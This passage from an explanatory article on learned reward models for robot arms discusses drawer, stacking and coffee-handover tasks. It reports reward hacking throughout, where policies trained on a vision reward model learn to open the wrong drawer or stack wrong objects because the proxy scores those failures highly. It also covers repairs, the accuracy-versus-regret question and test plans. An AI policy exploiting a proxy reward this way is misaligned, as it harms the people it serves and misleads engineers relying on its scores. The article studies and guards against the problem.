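Luo and colleagues fully trained policies on only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and used a real robot only for the drawer. They also did 20 smaller runs in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steer the policy's motions. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them. The researchers chose scenes where these failures were likely, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. The formula applies to other kinds of failure, but they tested the check only on this one.

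### Repairing the reward

With Robometer, wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point, so gentler training or stopping early can only limit them. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the requested drawer made the ranking worse.

One successful repair used a small classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer episodes, 288 of them from policies in training. The team tested it on a different starting policy, which had already been trained on learned rewards. When the classifier supplied the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures didn't increase.

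The other repair needs no labels. After each episode, a program loads the saved simulator states, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the arm opened the upper drawer, it still looks closed in these images, so the arm gets no credit for opening it.

Re-rendering lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, no wrong stacks remained and success rose from 19% to 82%.

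Two control experiments help explain why it worked. Rendering the images again without moving anything still produced many wrong-object failures. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm was too strict, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes.

Re-rendering requires a simulator, since nobody can move a real drawer back in recorded video. It could also hide damage in the coffee task. If the instruction is "bring me the coffee", the laptop is an unnamed object, so an arm that shoves it off the table would be scored on images in which the laptop is still in place. The engineer would need a separate penalty, computed from the original episode, for moving or wetting the laptop.

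### Accuracy and regret

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. They compared several stages of one model's training, and the model it started from, on three simulated tasks. Liang and colleagues similarly trained versions of Robometer with parts of its training removed, and found that policies learned two simulated tasks faster with the versions that ranked episodes better.

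However, Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that earns much less of the intended reward than it could.

These findings are compatible. A correlation of 0.83 means that better reward models usually gave better results, over a range that included poor models, but it doesn't guarantee the result for any single model. The correlation was also with task success, which Robometer did improve in the drawer experiment. A success rate doesn't distinguish wrong-object failures from other failures.

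A made-up example shows how a small average error in the reward can lead to a much worse policy. Suppose 17% of the starting policy's episodes are good handovers, which score 0.9 instead of 1. In another 1%, the arm holds the mug against a cardigan on a chair, which should score 0 but scores 1. The remaining 82% correctly score 0, so the mean error is 0.027. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts 86% good handovers and 14% cardigan episodes after training. At β = 0.02, which means stronger training on the same reward, it predicts 10% good handovers and 90% cardigan episodes.

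Something similar happened in two of the smaller drawer experiments, where training concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other. The success rate fell in both runs, so checking it would have caught these cases.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that fits this pattern. The proxy correlates with the intended reward on the starting policy's behaviour, but training on the proxy lowers the intended reward. They observed this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in language model training. In the drawer result, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training therefore made the robot worse, and the result counts as reward hacking, if the harm to the person from opening a wrong drawer is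 more than about 94% of the benefit of a success.

An engineer who looks only at a reward's accuracy can also misjudge how fast a policy will learn from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. Accuracy here depends only on the order of the scores. A coffee reward that gives 0.01 for dropping the mug at once, 0.02 for carrying it halfway and 1 for a handover ranks all three correctly, but an arm that never completes a handover would learn very little from it. The paper also shows that the best reward model for one starting policy may be a poor choice for another.

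Held-out accuracy is useful for discarding weak reward models, but the final choice should depend on how a model scores episodes from the policy it will train.

### The need for bad examples

Reward models make these mistakes partly because their training data contains few real failures. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three reward models with human judgments from RoboArena. In RoboArena, an evaluator gives the same task to several policies, whose identities are hidden, from similar starting conditions and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. The evaluator also chooses the better of a representative pair of attempts and explains why.

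The models ranked pairs of pick-and-place attempts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of the team's own recordings, all three models gave high rewards even though the lid hit a bowl and the instruction was to lift it without doing so. In another video, two of the models kept raising their scores while a robot spilled nuts outside a plate.

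Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to the prompt of a version of GPT-5. Written descriptions of common failures barely helped, but adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed examples of how the reward should change from moment to moment during a failure, which improved agreement by about 10%. The gains may be smaller in a new kitchen, because this was only one model and its prompt included failures from the tasks it was judging.

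Safe examples alone can't show how bad a failure is, just as tests on tables without a laptop couldn't show how much weight the reward put on crossing a laptop. Measuring a model's uncertainty doesn't solve this problem because, as Tian and colleagues point out, it is extremely hard to calibrate the rate of false successes using only successes.

One objection is that cameras don't capture enough. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these episodes well without force or touch readings. That answers the objection well when a lid visibly hits a bowl, but not when a handover squeezes somebody's fingers.

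The most useful failure examples are probably those that resemble success. Luo and colleagues recommend examples of the requested action performed on a different object in the same scene. Robometer's training already included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but they came from across a huge dataset, so the model could probably reject many of them without identifying which of two drawers the instruction referred to.

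Engineers can collect failures without causing accidents. Tian and colleagues mainly want laboratories and companies to keep data from failures that already happen. For the coffee arm, engineers could also stage failures with cold water, a broken laptop and a second mug.

### A test plan for the mug

Suppose engineers run the starting policy 300 times in a test kitchen, with a broken laptop and two mugs on the table. They swap the mugs' positions halfway through. People give each episode one label without seeing the reward's scores. The counts and scores here are invented.

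| Outcome | Source of the label | Episodes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean handover, recipient comfortable | Recipient | 54 | 0.80 |
| Clean handover, recipient uncomfortable | Recipient | 12 | 0.82 |
| Handover, but the laptop is wet | Absorbent paper on the keyboard | 9 | 0.78 |
| Wrong mug handed over | Observer who knows the request | 24 | 0.70 |
| Mug left beside the hand | Observer | 36 | 0.55 |
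| Mug dropped | Observer | 15 | 0.20 |
| Mug never arrives | Observer | 150 | 0.10 |

The overall mean is 0.38. Four unwanted outcomes score above it, so the check predicts that training will make all four more common, along with good handovers. The engineers should change the reward before training.

The uncomfortable handovers are best compared with comfortable ones, since the arm may be choosing between a quick release and a gentle one. With only 12 uncomfortable episodes, the difference of 0.02 is too small to trust, because chance could easily produce it if individual scores typically vary by 0.1. The engineers could record more handovers of both kinds or add a reward term for gentleness.

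After training, they repeat the same 300 arrangements and compare every row, not just the first. They should also count wet laptops across all episodes, including those where the arm dropped the mug, because an episode with one label can contain two problems. A few hundred trials can detect a large change, such as the tripling on the Franka arm, but may miss a rise from 3% to 5%.

Once the arm is in people's homes, engineers need measurements that don't come from the reward. The features that Merker and colleagues use (tilt, height, and distance to the laptop and person) are easy to log. But if the reward and the log use the same program to find the laptop, any laptop the program misses will be missing from both. A separate camera or program avoids this. The engineers can also count emergency stops, pushes on the arm and reported spills. These counts may fall because people have given up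 correcting the robot, so somebody should also ask the owners.

With the owners' permission, people should label a random sample of deliveries to estimate how often each outcome occurs. They should also review the highest-scoring deliveries, where an exploited reward is most likely to show. In one set of almost 21,000 drawer episodes that Luo and colleagues collected, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were failures involving the wrong object.

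Engineers need many deliveries to measure how often a rare accident happens. If 300 deliveries pass without a spill on a laptop, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such spills is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 deliveries without one, which would take one home almost three years at three coffees a day. With results pooled from 50 homes, it would take about three weeks, provided that all 50 arms run the same policy.
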